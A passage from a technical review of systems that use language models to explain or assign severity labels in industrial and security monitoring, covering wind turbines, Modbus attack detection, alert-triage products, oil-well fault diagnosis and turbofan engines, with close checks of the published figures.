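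The evidence for giving the model a structured summary is better. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that reports on the condition of industrial equipment. When the language model received raw maintenance data, 21.4% of its statements had no support in the evidence. With the same prompt and a structured summary, the figure was 0.3%. Another language model judged the statements, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is very large.

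Even accurate explanations might make operators too confident. *Evaluating LLM Adaptation Strategies in Physical Security Operations* (Lindberg and Christiansson, 2026) cites an experiment in which students did memory and visual tasks with AI assistance. The more competent students' confidence rose from 64% to 75%, while their accuracy fell from 74% to 73%. The students were not alarm operators, but a test of explanations should probably measure what people decide after reading them, as well as whether the explanations are accurate.

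### A wind-turbine label that depends on wording

A system can keep a language model out of detection and still let it affect severity. *Optimizing Performance of Equipment Fleets Under Dynamic Operating Conditions* (Chabane, Abdul-Nour and Komljenovic, 2025) describes software that monitors 1,997 wind turbines on 41 farms. The software compares each component's readings with the average for similar turbines nearby, smooths the difference over time and flags components that drift beyond a limit. The language model reads the anomalies together with manuals and maintenance records and writes a diagnosis, but it can't change the limit or the flag.

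The software then grades the turbine as normal, warning or critical using the score

λ₁R + λ₂N + λ₃(S + W)

R is the size of the deviation and N is how long it has lasted. S rises when the diagnosis contains words from a list of severe terms, and W rises when it cites past failures or manufacturers' warnings. R, N and the sum S + W each run from 0 to 1, and the three weights add up to 1.

The language model can keep an alarm from being labelled critical even though its part of the score is never negative, so this is not a raise-only rule. Suppose the weights are 0.3 for deviation, 0.3 for duration and 0.4 for the language model's part, and any score above 0.7 is critical. A turbine with the largest possible deviation for the longest possible time scores 0.6 from the measurements alone, so it is labelled critical only if the language model uses enough of the right words. Chabane and colleagues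 intend something like this, since they want a harmless spike to drop from critical to warning or even normal when the diagnosis supports it.

They acknowledge that a fixed word list can miss unusual descriptions of a fault and can overrate harmless events described in severe terms. A simple list might count the word "failure" in "no sign of imminent failure". Rewording a diagnosis could therefore change the label even if the meaning stayed the same. The system also stores its labels for later retrieval, so one overrated event could raise the score of the next.

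The system usefully attaches the statistical and language-based evidence to each label. With this evidence, a plant could grade turbines from the measurements alone, using cut-offs suited to those measurements, and flag for review any turbine whose grade disagrees with the diagnosis.

Hu and colleagues also let the language model influence their rule-based diagnosis indirectly, because it interprets notes that feed into that diagnosis. Compared with conventional statistical monitoring in a semiconductor factory, their system cut the time to detect a fault from 7.4 hours to 1.2 and engineers' triage time from 72 minutes per event to 18. The two systems differed in so many ways that these gains are weak evidence of the language model's role.

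### The closest matches

No one appears to have published a test, in a working plant or alarm centre, of a trained classifier that assigns several severity classes paired with a language model that only explains them. Several systems have part of this arrangement. The review *Large Language Models in Sensor-Driven Control Systems* describes interpretation after detection as the language model's usual role in monitoring.

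*AXIS* (Dutta, 2025), a master's dissertation, comes close to the explain-only part of this design. A trained neural network detects anomalies in a control system, other software identifies the sensors most responsible, and a language model uses these findings and retrieved documents to explain likely causes and remedies. *AgenticTwin* (2026) likewise uses language models to interpret what a digital-twin pipeline detects. Neither system grades the severity of the anomalies it detects.

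*A Spectral Interpretable Bearing Fault Diagnosis Framework Powered by Large Language Models* (Bao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses a trained classifier that gives a probability for each type of bearing fault, but doesn't grade severity. A fine-tuned language model then takes these probabilities along with other evidence and issues the final diagnosis, so it can overrule the classifier. If the label came directly from the classifier, the language model would only explain it.

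In the nearest study on alarm centres, Lindberg and Christiansson gave language models more power, letting them send guards to alarms in a simulated security control room. With worked examples in the prompt, the software had to reject 1.82% of the model's actions. Without examples, it rejected up to 26.62% when alarms came in clusters. Fixed rules were the fastest and cheapest way to dispatch the guards.

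The IBM system comes closest to having had an operational test. O'Donncha and colleagues evaluated it on about 1,500 assets at 14 sites, and report that it produces an assessment in 15 to 30 seconds. Practitioners estimate that doing this by hand takes 20 to 30 minutes. The system's output is only advisory. The language model itself assigns the category ("normal", "needs attention" or "not enough data"), and fixed rules determine it separately as a check.

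Leaving such grades to a language model alone would be risky. In *Collaborative AI Agents and Critics for Fault Detection and Cause Analysis* (2026), one language model classed 4,524 network faults as critical and another classed only 10. IBM's model agreed with the rules on 70% of assets with a general prompt, and on 91% when the prompt spelled out the rules' criteria. These percentages only measure how well the model follows the rules, and both could be wrong about the equipment. Since the rules already assign every asset a category, IBM could use that category as the label and have the language model explain it, which would avoid the disagreement on the remaining 9% of assets.

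## A network monitor that fixes its label before explaining it

IBM could take its labels from fixed rules because engineers had already written them. A power company that wants to spot attacks on its control network may have no such rules, and no recorded attacks to train a classifier on. In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, Kong and colleagues use GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to label each network message as normal or critical. The model gets a few examples in its prompt but no extra training. A second call to GPT-4o explains the label but can't change it.

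### One message and its record

The messages use Modbus, a simple protocol that lets control computers read values from field devices and send them commands. Software reduces each message to six fields: direction, function code (the kind of request), device number, length, time since the last message, and an exception code that reports errors. It groups lengths and times into a few ranges. For example, a 14-byte message falls into length range B2, and an 87-millisecond gap falls into B4, the longest time range.

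An invented message in this format might look like this:

`DIR:S2C FC:129 UNIT:U1 LEN:B1 IAT:B3 EX:2`

Here a device is replying to the control computer. Modbus devices add 128 to the function code when they can't carry out a request, so 129 means that request 1, which reads on/off outputs, has failed. Exception code 2 means that the request named an address the device doesn't have. The cause could be a configuration error or an intruder probing the device. The record for this message might be:

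| Part of the record | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Label | critical | First call |
| Confidence | 0.9 | First call |
| Rationale | Error reply after a long gap, possible probing of invalid addresses | First call |
| Evidence | FC:129, IAT:B3, EX:2 | Second call |
| Risk tags | function code, timing, exception | Second call |
| What-if edit | FC:129 → FC:003 | Second call |

The first prompt gives GPT-4o general principles instead of a list of bad codes: reading from a device is usually normal, an unexplained command to change something is suspicious, and machines tend to send messages at steady intervals. In the second call, the model receives the message and the label and must copy evidence exactly from the message. The output format for this call has no field for a label or a review flag, so the model can't record a different label or mark the existing one for review.

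### Accuracy on two public datasets

Kong and colleagues tested the system on two public datasets of Modbus traffic, CIC and LeMay. For comparison, they used the same information to train four classifiers, including LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, and DistilBERT, a small text classifier.

| Method | CIC accuracy | CIC critical recall | LeMay accuracy | LeMay critical recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
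| GPT-4o, prompt only | 0.984 | 0.963 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| LightGBM | 0.976 | 0.882 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DistilBERT | 0.974 | 0.879 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Kolmogorov-Arnold network | 0.972 | 0.873 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Logistic regression | 0.967 | 0.861 | 0.997 | 1.000 |

GPT-4o performed impressively for a model with no training on the task. On CIC, it caught more critical messages than any trained classifier and was more accurate overall. On LeMay, it caught every critical message but made more errors than the others. A company without labelled attacks could reasonably start with such a system.

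The difference in recall partly reflects how the researchers set up the methods. They chose the trained classifiers' thresholds to balance performance on the two classes, while GPT-4o's prompt steers it towards "critical" when a message looks odd. GPT-4o has no such threshold, because the software takes the label directly from its answer and stores the confidence without using it to set the label. If the company decided that a miss was 19 times as bad as a false alarm, it would have to reword the prompt and test the result.

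The CIC figures are also inconsistent with each other. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), so GPT-4o's recall of 0.9625 and F1 of 0.9804 imply a precision of about 0.999. Nearly all its errors must then have been missed attacks, but Kong and colleagues write that most were false alarms. GPT-4o's recall, F1 and accuracy together imply that about 41% of the test messages were critical. LightGBM's figures imply about 20%, even though both methods supposedly labelled the same messages.

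LightGBM's reported results can't all be correct, even on their own. Its average F1 over the two classes requires an F1 of 0.9975 on normal messages, but with 2.44% of all messages mislabeled, that F1 can't exceed about 0.988. GPT-4o may still have been better on CIC, but confirming that would require recounting the individual predictions.

The LeMay figures are consistent, but on a busy network they would mean more false alarms than an operator could handle. GPT-4o missed no critical messages, so all its errors were false alarms, 178 per 10,000 messages compared with LightGBM's 7. More than half of the test messages were critical, so those 178 amount to about 3.9% of the normal ones. A network that carries ten messages a second, nearly all of them normal, would therefore produce more than 33,000 false alarms a day with GPT-4o and over 1,000 even with LightGBM. At the recommended rate of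 one alarm every ten minutes, an operator can handle about 144 a day. Grouping repeated alarms would help, but probably not enough.

Monitoring this network would also cost roughly $360 to $1,230 a day, based on the researchers' estimate of $0.42 to $1.42 per 1,000 messages. They suggest first screening out obviously harmless traffic with a trained classifier. This would save money and reduce false alarms, but any attack the classifier discarded would never reach GPT-4o.

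Both datasets also make the task easier than it is in a real plant. They have only two classes, and Kong and colleagues expect performance to fall with finer grades of severity. Every CIC message sent during an attack counts as critical, even a routine one that may look the same as a normal message sent an hour earlier. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether GPT-4o could judge how bad the consequences of a particular message would be.

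### Testing an explanation by removing its evidence

Since each explanation cites specific fields, the researchers could test it by changing those fields and running the first call again. The first test kept only the cited evidence, so for the example message GPT-4o would receive just `FC:129 IAT:B3 EX:2`. In 95.64% of cases the label stayed the same and the confidence didn't fall, so the cited fields were usually enough to produce the label. This test is fairly easy to pass, because an explanation that cited all six fields would succeed as long as the model repeated its answer, even if only one field mattered.

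The second test removed the cited evidence and kept the rest of the message, leaving `DIR:S2C UNIT:U1 LEN:B1` in this example. The label flipped in 73.15% of cases overall, 95.27% for critical messages and 44.19% for normal ones. The figure for critical messages is good evidence of faithfulness, meaning that the explanation identifies what the label depended on. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also removed fields at random to see how often any gap in a message changes the label.

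The lower figure for normal messages doesn't necessarily mean their explanations were unfaithful. A message is normal because nothing in it looks suspicious, so removing two ordinary fields may leave three or four others. Some of the flips that did occur could be side effects of the test, because GPT-4o is prompted to treat malformed function codes as critical, and a message with its function code removed may look malformed.

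The third test applied the single what-if edit that the second call had proposed, which flipped the label in only 23.43% of cases. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) defines a faithful edit as one that changes the model's own prediction, so more than three quarters of these edits failed. Some may have failed because one change wasn't enough. In the example, changing the function code to 3 leaves the exception code in place, so GPT-4o might still call the message critical.

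The problem isn't specific to Modbus. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes such self-generated edits as unreliable and recommends checking each one in a fresh context, where the model can't see its earlier answer. An operator shouldn't believe a sentence like "this would have been normal with function code 3" unless software has checked it. With so few fields, the software could try every single edit and report one that changes the label.

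All three tests compare the explanation with the model's behaviour, so an explanation can pass them even if the label is wrong. In a separate check, all the cited evidence appeared word for word in the message, but this rules out only invented evidence.

In 1.13% of critical cases, the explanation cited no high-risk field. Kong and colleagues mark these for "silent retry and monitoring" but don't specify which call the software repeats. If it repeats the first call, which sets the label, a critical label could become normal without the operator knowing. The retry should rerun only the explanation, and the failed attempt should stay in the log.

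### Two calls to the same model

Separating the calls lets an engineer rewrite the explanation prompt without affecting the label. If one call produced both, a request for shorter explanations might change some labels by accident. With two calls, a replay test with stored labels should show no label changes after the rewrite.

Separate calls don't protect the label from the model, however. GPT-4o still decides whether a message is critical, so the label is subject to the instability that researchers have measured in language models' severity judgements. An update to GPT-4o can also change both the label and the explanation. The model would justify the new label just as fluently, so an operator who read only the explanations might not notice the change. In the digital-twin detector, by contrast, fixed constraints raise the alarm, so a new language model could change only the text.

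Such an update can come without notice, and *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) gives a possible example. A database function written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day, but the next day the model's output failed a test for safe encoding. The researchers suspect an unannounced change in the supplier's infrastructure, although random variation could also explain a single failure.

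A supplier can also withdraw the model. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left it available to software developers at the time. A thread on OpenAI's community forum gives 14 January 2027 as its shutdown date, after which OpenAI would no longer accept requests for it. A company that had built this monitor would then need to choose a new model and validate both the labels and the explanations again.

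There is a way around this because the messages are so simple. With one device, two directions, ten function codes, four length ranges, five time ranges and three exception codes, there are only 2 × 10 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 1,200 possible messages. GPT-4o could label each of them once, and an engineer could review the list. The monitor would then look up each label in a fixed table, which the company could put under management of change. A model update couldn't alter the table, and labelling would cost almost nothing per day. This wouldn't work for free text or detailed sensor readings, but it would keep most of what GPT-4o contributes here.

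### Vendors that put the reasoning first

GPT-4o writes its label before its rationale in the first call, so the rationale can't influence the label. Some security vendors prefer the opposite order. CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* claims that a model is more accurate when it reasons through an alert before giving its verdict, and that analysts can review its reasoning. That verdict is whether the alert is a real threat, not how severe the threat is.

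In the supporting research, *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model on 388,336 alerts that people had labelled and compared it with a model trained to give only a label. The reasoning model's gain looks solid. At the strictest confidence setting, it identified 53.0% of the real threats, compared with 34.7% for the label-only model, and both had a precision of 98% to 99%.

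The larger gain, on harmless alerts that software could close automatically, is less convincing. The reasoning model identified 64.8% of them and the label-only model 21.8%. CrowdStrike presents these figures as recall at 98% precision, but on the test data the reasoning model's precision was 90.8% and the label-only model's was 98.3%. Of every 1,000 alerts that the reasoning model closed, about 92 would have been real threats, compared with 17 for the label-only model.

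Reasoning before labeling also makes it harder to set a threshold. The model has already written a justification for its label, so it gives the label a probability near 100% whether or not it is right. Khanna and colleagues had to train a second language model to estimate the probability that each verdict was correct.

Readable reasoning also lowered accuracy at first. An automatic search for the best prompt initially produced instructions with fixed cut-offs, such as calling an alert harmless if the activity was common enough. These reached about 87.5% accuracy on the validation data. The researchers considered them brittle and unhelpful to analysts, but the more readable prompt that replaced them scored 72.0%. Extensive training raised this to 87.7%, about the same as the cut-offs. The cut-offs might have done worse on later data, but their accuracy suggests that much of the task didn't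 need written reasoning.

Analysts can review the reasoning, but it may not show why the model chose its verdict. For some difficult training examples, a language model received the correct answer and wrote an argument for it, and another model kept the arguments that read like independent analysis. The main results measure the accuracy and confidence of the verdicts, not whether the reasoning is faithful. The evidence-removal tests from the Modbus study would be a useful addition.

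The same paper gives a reason not to generalise from GPT-4o's high recall on Modbus. Without special training, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recognised only 47.0% of the real threats in a sample of 1,000 alerts and classed the other threats as harmless.

### Products that act on the model's verdict

Several commercial products already use a language model to filter the alerts people see. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent classifies alerts as real or false and closes the false ones itself, which requires permission to manage alerts. For email alerts, authorised analysts can correct a verdict and have the agent apply the lesson to similar cases. Microsoft logs these lessons and lets administrators reject them, but each one can still change future labels.

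Google's agent also gives a verdict and a confidence level. Google's *Agentic Automation* explains how a customer can use these to close an alert or to cut a computer off from the network. Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* says that if someone reruns the agent on an alert, the system keeps both results. An auditor could then compare them. Google reports that it checks the agent's verdicts against those of human analysts, but TechInformed, a trade publication, notes that Google's announcement gives no false-positive rates.

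Wazuh's *Alert triage* documents a similar product, in which the language model decides whether to escalate or suppress an alert and gives it a risk score that the company calls "a calibrated severity". Customers can write hard rules that run before the model, but these rules close alerts and don't guarantee that a person will see a serious one.

Canale (*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, 2026) used a simulated company network to measure how much such a guarantee might help. When language models could close any alert, they cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to about 3. But they also closed every alert for 12 to 17 (depending on the model) of the 39 attacks that the earlier software had detected.

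Canale then built a system that sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts and let Google's Gemini 4 close the others only if it reported a confidence of at least 0.9. In three simulations, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict, and the model lost none of the other 25. False alarms still fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulations, the model lost four attacks. Much of the improvement over the first system came from better detection before the model ran, rather than from the restrictions. When Canale removed the limits on what the model could close, it lost four more attacks in the original simulations, while false alarms fell by 2.5 a day.

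## An oil-well classifier whose labels a language model reviews

Canale's restrictions limited which alerts a language model could close. Another approach is to let the model mark a label invalid but not change it. In *An Explainable LLM Agent Layer for Open-World Anomaly Detection in Oil Wells*, Lopes, Vieira and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model checks the names that trained models give to faults in offshore wells. They used Qwen3.5-397B, a large general-purpose model from Alibaba. It receives measurements computed from the sensors, ranks the likely causes and marks the proposed name valid or invalid, with reasons. The researchers call it a companion to the trained models, not a replacement.

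The labels here are types of fault, such as a blocked pipe, not severity grades. But the type can determine the severity. The researchers give the model a description of a wrongly closed safety valve that includes the line "Severity: critical", and in a plant that looked up severity by fault type, changing the type would also change the severity. The arithmetic of accepting and rejecting labels is also the same for fault types and severity grades.

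The measured rates may not apply to severity labels, though. Severity depends on consequences, which these sensors don't measure. Severity classes also have an order, so a wrong label can be too high or too low, and too low is usually worse. Confusing two fault types may do no harm if both are equally serious.

### From sensor readings to a verdict

The recordings come from 3W, a public dataset that the Brazilian oil company Petrobras started. *3W Dataset 2.0.0* (Vargas, Melo Junior and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,119 real recordings, 1,089 simulated ones and 20 that experts drew by hand. Each shows either normal operation or one of nine faults. Lopes and colleagues use the real and simulated recordings, with readings from four sensors that measure pressure and temperature deep in the well and at the valve assembly on the seabed.

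Software first compares each sensor's readings during the event with those before it. Suppose a pressure, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.40 before the event, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.70 during it. The software describes this rise of six standard deviations as a large increase, because any change of three or more counts as large. The model receives 13 such measures per sensor, along with a profile of each fault. When a safety valve closes by mistake, for example, pressure rises below the valve and falls above it. *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* found that language models diagnosed faults best from summarised statistics like these.

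In the first test, the model saw no proposed label. Its first choice was right for 35.1% of 191 events, and the right fault was among its top three for 63.9%. Random guessing among nine faults would score 11.1% and 33.3%. The model did best on closed safety valves, with 86.4%, and worst on hydrate (an ice-like deposit) in the service line, which it named first in only 1 of 14 cases. Two of the nine faults, unstable flow and rapid loss of production, are symptoms that several of the others can cause, so the researchers left them out of the later tests.

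The second test covered the other seven faults. The researchers showed the model 187 proposed labels, some correct and some deliberately wrong:

| Proposed label | Marked valid | Marked invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 49 | 149 |
| Wrong | 10 | 28 | 38 |

The language model accepted 67.1% of the correct labels and rejected 73.7% of the wrong ones. Of the 110 labels it marked valid, 100 were correct, a precision of 0.91. Marking every label valid would already have given a precision of 0.80, because 79.7% of the proposed labels were correct. Of the 77 labels the model marked invalid, 49 were actually correct.

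### Whether the model gives a second opinion

The model's ranking also seems to depend on the label it is given. On the same seven faults, it ranked the correct fault first in about 39% of cases with no label and in 67% with the correct label. The instructions differed between the two tests, which may explain part of the gap, but a ranking that shifts this much towards the label isn't an independent check on it.

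A plant could hide the label from the model and raise a flag whenever the label was missing from the model's top three guesses. In the first test, this rule would have flagged about 32% of correct labels for the seven faults, compared with the 33% the model rejected when it could see them. If the model's wrong guesses were spread evenly over the other faults, the rule would also catch about 71% of randomly chosen wrong labels. That nearly matches the result of the second test, so showing the model the label may have helped very little.

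### If a rejection changed the label

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 events and gets 950 right. At the measured rates, the language model would reject about 312 of the correct labels and 37 of the 50 wrong ones. If its rejections were binding, the plant would throw out more than eight correct labels for every wrong one.

The balance depends on the classifier's accuracy, a. Rejections are more often right than wrong only if

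(1 − a) × 0.737 > a × 0.329

which means that a must be below about 69%. The samples were small, so both rates are uncertain, but even the most favourable ends of the researchers' 95% confidence intervals would raise this limit only to about 77%.

A rejected label also needs a replacement, since an event without a label may alert nobody. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) studies when to replace an answer that most of a model's attempts agree on. It defines a rescue as replacing a wrong answer with a right one, and a regression as the opposite. Swapping one wrong answer for another leaves accuracy unchanged. If the plant replaced each rejected label with the model's top alternative, all 312 rejections of correct labels would be regressions. If that alternative were right 39% of the time, the model's unaided rate, about 14 of the 37 rejections of wrong labels would be rescues.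 The classifier's accuracy would then fall from 95% to 65%.

Other classifiers have been less accurate on this dataset. Turan and Jäschke, in *Classification of undesirable events in oil well operation*, trained a decision tree that correctly identified 88% of cases, averaged over the classes. Marins, Barros and colleagues (2021), in *Fault detection and classification in oil wells and production/service lines*, reached 94% with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. But their accuracy was only 51% on real faults that were still developing. The next table applies Lopes and colleagues' rates to these accuracies, again for 1,000 events and on the assumption that a human reviewer always finds the right label.

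| Correct labels at first | Correct labels rejected | Wrong labels rejected | Correct labels if rejections bind | Correct labels after human review | Checks per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 312 | 37 | 652 | 987 | 9.5 |
| 880 | 289 | 88 | 625 | 968 | 4.3 |
| 510 | 168 | 361 | 483 | 871 | 1.5 |

The bottom row is the best case for making the model's rejections binding, because most of the rejected labels there are wrong. The plant would still lose accuracy, since the model is better at detecting a wrong label than at supplying the right one. A person who checked the same rejections would correct 361 labels, with one and a half checks per correction.

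Some designs let the language model make the final decision. In *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025), for example, rules propose a diagnosis, and a language model assesses it and issues the verdict. Older experiments with text classifiers had mixed results. In *Small Models are Valuable Plug-ins for Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3.5 sensibly tended to override a trained classifier when the classifier's confidence was low, but how often it did so and how often it was right varied greatly between datasets. *Supervised Knowledge Makes Large Language Models Better In-context Learners* (2023) found that a small Llama model's reversals beat random guessing on only half the tasks. Current models are much stronger, so a plant that wanted the model's rejections to be binding would need to measure, with its own classifier and model, how often the model corrects wrong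 labels and how often it overturns correct ones.

### Random mistakes and real ones

All these calculations assume that the model would reject a classifier's real mistakes as often as it rejected the wrong labels in the test. But the researchers made each wrong label by picking another of the seven faults at random. The resulting estimate is probably optimistic because the wrong labels weren't limited to the fault most easily confused with the true one, though the researchers call it conservative for the same reason. A classifier tends to confuse faults that look alike, and a reviewer with the same sensor data would also find those mistakes hardest to spot.

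Marins and colleagues' random forest, for example, mistook hydrate in the production line for severe slugging, in which liquid repeatedly blocks the pipe and then surges through. Turan and Jäschke put this error at 15% of hydrate cases. The mistake is natural because a hydrate blockage can cause slugging. The language model reviewed both labels poorly, rejecting 41% of correct slugging labels and 47% of correct hydrate labels, compared with 60% of wrong labels for each fault. The published percentages are consistent with only five wrong labels per fault, so this modest difference could be due to chance.

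If the model caught only half of the real mistakes, a reviewer working with the 95% accurate classifier would need 13.5 checks per error found instead of 9.5. A better test would use a trained classifier's actual output. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026), which also studies fault diagnosis, gives the language model a trained specialist's real predictions in one condition and deliberately wrong labels in others.

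The 22 test events for the closed safety valve were also almost certainly among the recordings used to build its profile. The profile draws on 38 recordings, and Vargas and colleagues count exactly 38 recordings of that fault in the whole dataset. This overlap may partly explain why the model accepted 95% of the correct labels for this fault.

The simulated recordings could have given the classifier another shortcut. Petrobras added the deep temperature sensor to the dataset after the simulations, so its readings are blank in every simulated recording, and Lopes and colleagues fill such gaps with zeros. They added simulated recordings only for faults with fewer than 30 real ones, so a flat line of zeros could help the classifier identify the fault. Some of the test events were probably simulated, since the researchers tested 15 events with a sudden rise in water content and 3W has only four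 real ones. Turan and Jäschke avoided a similar problem by removing from the real recordings two sensors that the simulations lacked.

Lopes and colleagues also acknowledge that they ran the model only once per event, so nobody knows how many verdicts would change on a second run. The *Trustworthy* architecture bases its confidence on the share of repeated runs that agree, and the same method would show which rejections are stable. Lopes and colleagues acknowledge too that they did not compare the model with other language models or with simpler software that uses the same measurements. A short program that matched the 13 measures to the profiles might do as well as the model.

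The most important missing comparison is with the classifier's own confidence. A plant could send the least confident labels to a person with little extra effort. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) describes a classifier's highest class probability as a remarkably strong baseline for spotting its errors, but notes that it can't easily reveal confident mistakes. The language model would be most useful if it caught confident mistakes, but Lopes and colleagues' data can't show whether it does.

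### Faults missing from the classifier's list

The case for review is stronger when a fault is new, because none of the classifier's labels is then correct. The trained models that Lopes and colleagues build on include a detector for new faults, which measures how far an event lies from the known ones. Software then groups similar outliers but does not name the groups.

In the third test, the researchers removed the profiles of some faults and asked the model whether each event matched any that remained. It flagged 548 of 611 events (89.7%) as new and proposed a name for each. Some of the names were good. It called the closed safety valve a "Downhole Isolation Event with Wellhead Depressurization", which an engineer could probably interpret without knowing the official term. But all 51 names for a sudden rise in water content were different, so the researchers had to assemble a common one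 from the most frequent words. Five of the seven hidden faults received a stable name according to the abstract, but six did according to the summary of results.

The 89.7% detection rate for new faults is hard to interpret because the researchers don't report how often the model called a known fault new. A program that called everything new would have scored 100%. If 10 of 1,000 events were new and the model also called 10% of the known ones new, an engineer would receive about 9 correct reports of new faults and 99 false ones. The researchers also used events more than once (the 99 safety-valve trials came from at most 38 recordings), so their confidence interval of 87.0% to 91.9% is too narrow.

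Broken sensors complicate the result further. The deep gauges often fail as a fault begins, and for four of the seven faults the model tended to describe the event as a loss of sensor data with some symptom higher up the well. For example, it named mineral scale in a control valve "Downhole Telemetry Loss with Wellhead Pressure Buildup". Lopes and colleagues accept that the detection rate reflects dead gauges as well as new faults, and they propose a retest on events with continuous readings. Until then, an engineer should see the readings beside the name, or a crew may go and repair a gauge while the valve clogs.

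The language model can name these groups without controlling the labels, so it can do this even in an explain-only system. The trained detector can decide which events are new.

### What the flag costs to check

If rejections only raise a review flag, the plant keeps all 950 correct labels in the first example, but someone has to check the flagged events. The model would flag 349 of the 1,000 events. At an assumed 10 minutes per check, reviewing them would take about 58 hours and find 37 errors, or 95 minutes per error. Checking 349 events at random would take just as long and find about 17 errors.

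The flag therefore roughly doubles the number of mistakes a reviewer finds per hour, if the model catches real mistakes as reliably as random ones. Whether that is enough depends on the cost of a wrong label. Vargas and colleagues note that hydrate blockages cause large production losses and are expensive to clear, so catching one mislabeled blockage early could pay for many checks. If a fault is cheap to fix, 95 minutes of an engineer's time may cost more than the mistake.

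Reviewers may also stop taking the flag seriously. Marins and colleagues warn that operators lose confidence in a system with each false positive, and here about nine in ten flags would be false. A tired reviewer could easily start approving labels without looking at the readings, and the plant would then be paying for checks that don't find the errors.

Using the flag only for some faults would reduce this problem. For closed safety valves, the model rejected 1 of 22 correct labels and apparently 4 of 5 wrong ones. With a 95% accurate classifier, nearly half the flags on that fault would be right, although the overlap with the profile makes this figure doubtful. For hydrate in the service line, the model rejected 71% of correct labels and 75% of wrong ones. Lopes and colleagues describe the model as a skeptic on this fault and consider that the right way for a companion to fail. But a flag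 that appears almost as often for correct labels as for wrong ones gives the reviewer hardly any information, so a plant would do better to switch it off for that fault.

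## Engine diagnoses in which the language model stated its own severity

In the oil-well tests, an event already had a label when the language model judged it. In some systems, events have no label beforehand, so the only severity the operator sees is the one the language model writes. Zhaohui Wang tested such a system in *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems*, mostly on CMAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated turbofan engines that run until they fail. The language model sometimes stated a lower severity than the readings suggested, but it is unclear from the published counts how often.

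### From sensor readings to a diagnosis

A small neural network trained on the engine's normal behaviour processes every set of readings, and software computes an anomaly score from its output. One possible score is the network's prediction error divided by its usual error. For example, if the network predicts a temperature of 640 degrees and is usually off by 2, a reading of 645.2 scores (645.2 − 640) / 2 = 2.6.

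The main language model, MiniMax-M2.5, took an average of 14.4 seconds to answer, too slow to call on every reading. A trigger therefore calls it only when a risk score reaches a threshold, then waits at least five time steps before calling again. Wang compared eight formulas for the risk score, and the anomaly score alone worked best. With it, calling the model at 6.2% of time steps kept missed critical events below 5%, whereas adding the network's uncertainty required calls at 25% of steps. In the tests with MiniMax, the trigger called it at fewer than 0.5% of steps, so many critical events probably got no diagnosis.

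The language model may also influence the trigger. In the version with an adjustable threshold, the diagnosis is one of the inputs to the adjustment, but the published formulas don't show how it affects the threshold. If a mild diagnosis raised the threshold, a model that underrated the severity of one event would also make a second check of the engine less likely.

A program gives each diagnosis a grounding score from 0 to 1. It awards a quarter point for each of the following:

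- at least two sensor values in the text
- at least one key indicator
- a severity consistent with the anomaly level
- a stated confidence between 0.1 and 0.99

The last check only tests the format. The confidence may be a poor guide, because Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model Wang also tested, had a lower average grounding score than MiniMax (0.875 versus 0.960) but a higher average confidence (0.81 versus 0.69).

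### How many severities were too low

Of 1,600 diagnoses, 872 scored 1.0, 615 scored 0.75, and the other 113 scored lower. In 99 of those 113, the language model assigned low or medium severity although the anomaly score was above 2.0. The text lacked specific sensor readings in 97 of the 113, so at least 83 diagnoses had both faults.

Wang then describes 20 cases as safety-critical because the anomaly score exceeded 2.0 and the model reported low or medium severity. Wang defines the 99 cases the same way, so taken literally, the definition would make all 99 safety-critical. Perhaps the 20 were engines closer to failure, or the 99 include other kinds of mismatch, but Wang doesn't explain the difference. Anyone who quotes the 20 as the number of dangerous errors should also quote the 99.

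The count of 99 mismatches is a minimum because it excludes diagnoses that scored 0.75, which is the score a diagnosis gets if it fails only the severity check. Wang writes that a score of 0.75 requires a consistent severity, but passing any three of the four checks is enough. If every diagnosis that scored 0.75 had failed the severity check, there would be 714 mismatches. The true share of mismatches is therefore between 6% and 45%.

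The share among serious events is also unknown, because Wang doesn't report how many events scored above 2.0. One of the triggers calls the language model at an anomaly score of 1.0, so some of the 1,600 calls may have concerned scores between 1 and 2, for which a low severity could be right.

MiniMax probably made all the errors. The paper's appendix attributes the 1,600 diagnoses to that model and gives a running time of about 6.5 hours, and 1,600 calls at 14.4 seconds each would take 6.4 hours. The paper gives no separate error count for Llama, whose lower grounding score suggests it did worse.

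### Whether the anomaly score can mark severity

Very unusual readings can be harmless, and a dangerous fault can start with a small change, so the language model may have been right in some of the 99 mismatches.

CMAPSS allows a better check because it records how many cycles each engine has left. Wang reports how remaining life relates to the system's risk signal, but not how it relates to the stated severities. The correlation with the risk signal was −0.36, so the signal tended only weakly to be higher in engines closer to failure. In the last 50 cycles before failure, its average rise from one step to the next was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

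The mismatch counts measure the language model's errors only if the anomaly score is a good enough standard for judging severity. If it is, software could set the severity from the score and let the model explain it. Otherwise, nobody knows how reliable the model's severities are. Having the model set severity would be justified only if it predicted consequences better than the score did, and testing that requires comparing both with what happened to the engines.

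### The proposed cross-check

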